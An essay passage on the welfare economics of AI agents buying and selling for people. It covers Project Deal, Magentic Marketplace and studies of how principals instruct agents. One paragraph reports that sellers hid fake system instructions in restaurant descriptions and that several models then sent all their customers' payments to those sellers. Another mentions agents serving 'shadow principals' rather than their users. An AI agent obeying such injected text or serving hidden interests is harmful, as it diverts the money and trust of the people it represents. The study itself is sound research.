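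Perrier's limit on the harm a delegate can do, which an earlier section gave in a looser form, is more informative than the theorem. If the delegate buys z when the best affordable bundle for its principal was z*, the principal loses at most D(z) − D(z*). A delegate that overrates every bundle by the same amount therefore does no harm. Ben's agent overrated the bicycle by 5 and valued his money correctly, so Ben could lose at most 5, and he lost 4.

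### Judging welfare from inconsistent choices

All of this assumes that Ben has a definite valuation. People often choose differently when the same options are presented in another way, and then it is unclear which choice reveals what is good for them. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a cautious rule. Roughly, x is better than y for a person if they never choose y when x is available, however the options are presented.

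Suppose Ben is choosing between three hotels. He prefers the Astor to the Bell when a website lists nightly rates, but the Bell to the Astor when it lists the total with fees. He never picks the Crown when he could have either of the others. By this rule, the Astor and the Bell are both better than the Crown, but neither is better than the other. An agent therefore fails him only if it books the Crown.

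The rule cannot produce a cycle, as long as the person would choose something from any set of options. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, someone offered all three could choose none of them, because a better option would always be available. When a person's choices are fully consistent, the rule gives the same ranking as standard economics. The more their choices vary, the fewer options it can rank.

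In a later paper, Bernheim explains that this approach defines welfare directly by choice, without reference to well-being or underlying objectives. This makes Perrier's theorem hard to apply. Ben has no single welfare function that ranks the Astor against the Bell, so the gap D has no definite value for an agent that picks one of them. One can still ask whether the agent chose something that Ben would always have rejected.

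The rule is harder to apply to an AI agent's own choices, because they depend on its prompt. A language model told to buy the cheapest laptop will choose differently from one told to buy the fastest, and for nearly any two laptops, one prompt would lead the model to choose the first and another would lead it to choose the second. If every prompt counts as just another way of presenting the options, the rule can rank almost none of them, and every allocation counts as efficient.

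The alternative is to hold the objective in the prompt fixed and vary only its presentation, such as the order of the menu. This requires deciding which words state the objective. "Find me a good laptop" and "find me a good laptop at a fair price" might be two phrasings of one request or two different requests. Telling a model to act as an economist is similarly ambiguous.

For a delegate, it makes more sense to apply the rule to the principal's choices and ask whether the agent bought something that the principal would never have chosen over an available alternative. This avoids interpreting prompts, but it requires a record of the principal's choices, and people delegate partly to avoid making those choices.

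### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods for real people. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they might buy or sell, and at what prices. Each then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents traded on Slack and could not consult the employees they represented.

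Anthropic ran four parallel markets with the same people and goods. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants later exchanged the actual goods, but only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets. Agents in that market made 186 deals from more than 500 listings, worth just over $4,000 in total.

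Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it received $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price across the four markets was about $20, so these differences were about 13 and 12 per cent of the average price.

In two of the markets, the same person sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer, for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. The bicycle went to the same buyer either way, so the better agent only moved $27 from the buyer to the seller.

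People showed little sign of noticing which model they had. On a seven-point scale where the middle means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results without knowing this, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference. But if customers can't tell a weak agent from a strong one, they have little reason to switch to the stronger one.

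Anthropic measured prices and satisfaction, but neither measure shows how many worthwhile trades the agents missed. People wouldn't report dissatisfaction with a deal that no agent proposed. To count the missed trades, the researchers would have needed to know how much each person valued each item, including the hundreds that didn't sell. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a model of taxation when agents act for people, similarly uses both the user's preferences and the feasible alternatives to evaluate an agent's action.

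The number of deals is weak evidence about efficiency. In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Opus may have found gains that Haiku overlooked, or it may have won deals that other agents would otherwise have made. The four markets had 782 deals in total, so the three that didn't count averaged about 199, compared with 186 in the all-Opus market that did. Two of those three included Haiku, so there is no sign that weaker agents reduced total trade.

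One agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny how accurately Claude had modelled his taste, but a second copy is presumably worth much less to him than the first. If it was worth less to him than to the seller, the sale reduced total surplus, as in the first row of the bicycle table. It would still count as a success if we measured success by the number of completed deals.

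Another participant told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls. Whether that was a waste depends on which of Perrier's labels applies to the agent. If it is a delegate, the balls were worth only whatever pleasure the participant took in the gift, but the agent's own enjoyment would count too if it is a welfare subject.

### Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues could measure missed gains because they invented the customers and set what each order was worth to them. In this simulation by Microsoft and Arizona State University, AI agents represent 100 customers and the 300 restaurants they can choose from. Each customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music. An order that meets all of a customer's requirements is worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other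 order is worth nothing.

For example, if the dishes cost $20 on average, a suitable order is worth $40. A customer who pays $18 for it gains $22, but one who pays $18 at a restaurant without live music loses $18. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses, and it is highest when everyone orders from the cheapest suitable restaurant.

When the search tool returned the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to this maximum. When the agents had to write their own queries and page through the results, welfare was lower. The proprietary models still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores amenities, so talking to the restaurants' agents seems to have given them useful information.

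Longer lists of results made the agents' choices worse. When the number of results rose from three to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A perfect optimiser could ignore the extra options, so this loss comes from how the models had learned to act. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the restaurants on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its outcomes didn't improve either.

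A likely reason is that the agents tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the setting, they chose the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an agent with a long list contacts more unsuitable restaurants, so its first offer is more likely to be bad. The bias also gives businesses a reason to compete on speed, since replying first typically made a sale 10 to 30 times as likely as replying third. A platform could probably weaken the bias by holding offers until several have arrived.

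Consumer welfare leaves out what the restaurants receive, so the published figures overstate the loss of joint surplus when an agent buys a suitable meal but pays too much for it.

Each agent's instructions described its customer's needs and told it to maximise the customer's utility, so Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to the agents' mistakes rather than to a conflict of interest. In Perrier's terms, the objective was right but the agent failed to maximise it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found similar mistakes, including overspending, in other consumer negotiations. The loss-making contracts in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* are another example.

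Sellers can also cause such mistakes deliberately. When restaurants hid fake system instructions in their descriptions, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to those restaurants, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better.

### What principals tell their agents

Real people seldom describe their needs as precisely as Microsoft's simulated customers do. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The agent followed the request, but the traveller hadn't thought to rule out such a layover. In the paper's experiment, about half of the participants conveyed their preferences better through examples of their choices than through a written prompt.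 A quarter did better with a prompt, and the method made no difference for the remaining quarter.

*Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's sequel to Project Deal, distinguishes losses that arise in trading from losses caused by agents' poor information about the people they represent. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded to find them one they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking put 61 per cent of pairs in the same order as its principal's, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the participants. Taste in books is unusually hard to convey in five minutes, so the balance between the two losses may differ for goods with a clear reservation price.

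The quality of instructions also varies between people. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had participants write instructions for agents that negotiated for them as buyers or sellers, and compared the results with negotiations between people. The agents' outcomes were, if anything, more spread out than the people's. The researchers then paired each agent with different counterparts, and found that who had written an agent's instructions mattered as much to the outcome as the information or code that agents shared, and often more.

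Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", and warn that differences in it could become a new source of inequality. In their study, agents bargained over cars. According to notes on a talk about the study, weak prompts set only strict limits, such as a maximum price, while good prompts gave a rich set of instructions. Fluency affects efficiency only when poor instructions cause a worthwhile sale to fail or a bad one to go through.

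Project Deal's results seem to conflict with those of Imas and colleagues, and Anthropic acknowledges some tension. People who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, and the choice of model mattered much more. One possible explanation is that Anthropic built each agent's prompt from an interview with Claude, which may have evened out differences in how well people write instructions. Anthropic also tested only aggressiveness, which is a small part of what an instruction can convey.

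Principals can also be wrong about which tactics will serve them. MIT Sloan reports that many entrants in Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition expected a ruthless agent to do best, but such agents tended to do worse. An agent may also serve the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers, whom Stocker and Lehr (2025) call "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. Better instructions from the user would not necessarily stop the agent from serving those aims.

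Telling an agent more about its principal can also hurt the principal. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, gave a buyer's agent a written description of its principal. Sellers could infer the principal's willingness to pay almost one for one from the agent's side of the conversation alone, although the agent never stated it. Alavi and Nozari argue that no prompt can prevent this, because the leak comes from the same description that lets the agent shop well. They propose changing the system's architecture instead, with some loss of personalisation. The leak need not reduce the total surplus, but it can leave the buyer with less of it. A seller who works out that the bicycle is worth 75 to Ben can ask for 74 and still make the sale, leaving Ben with a gain of 1.
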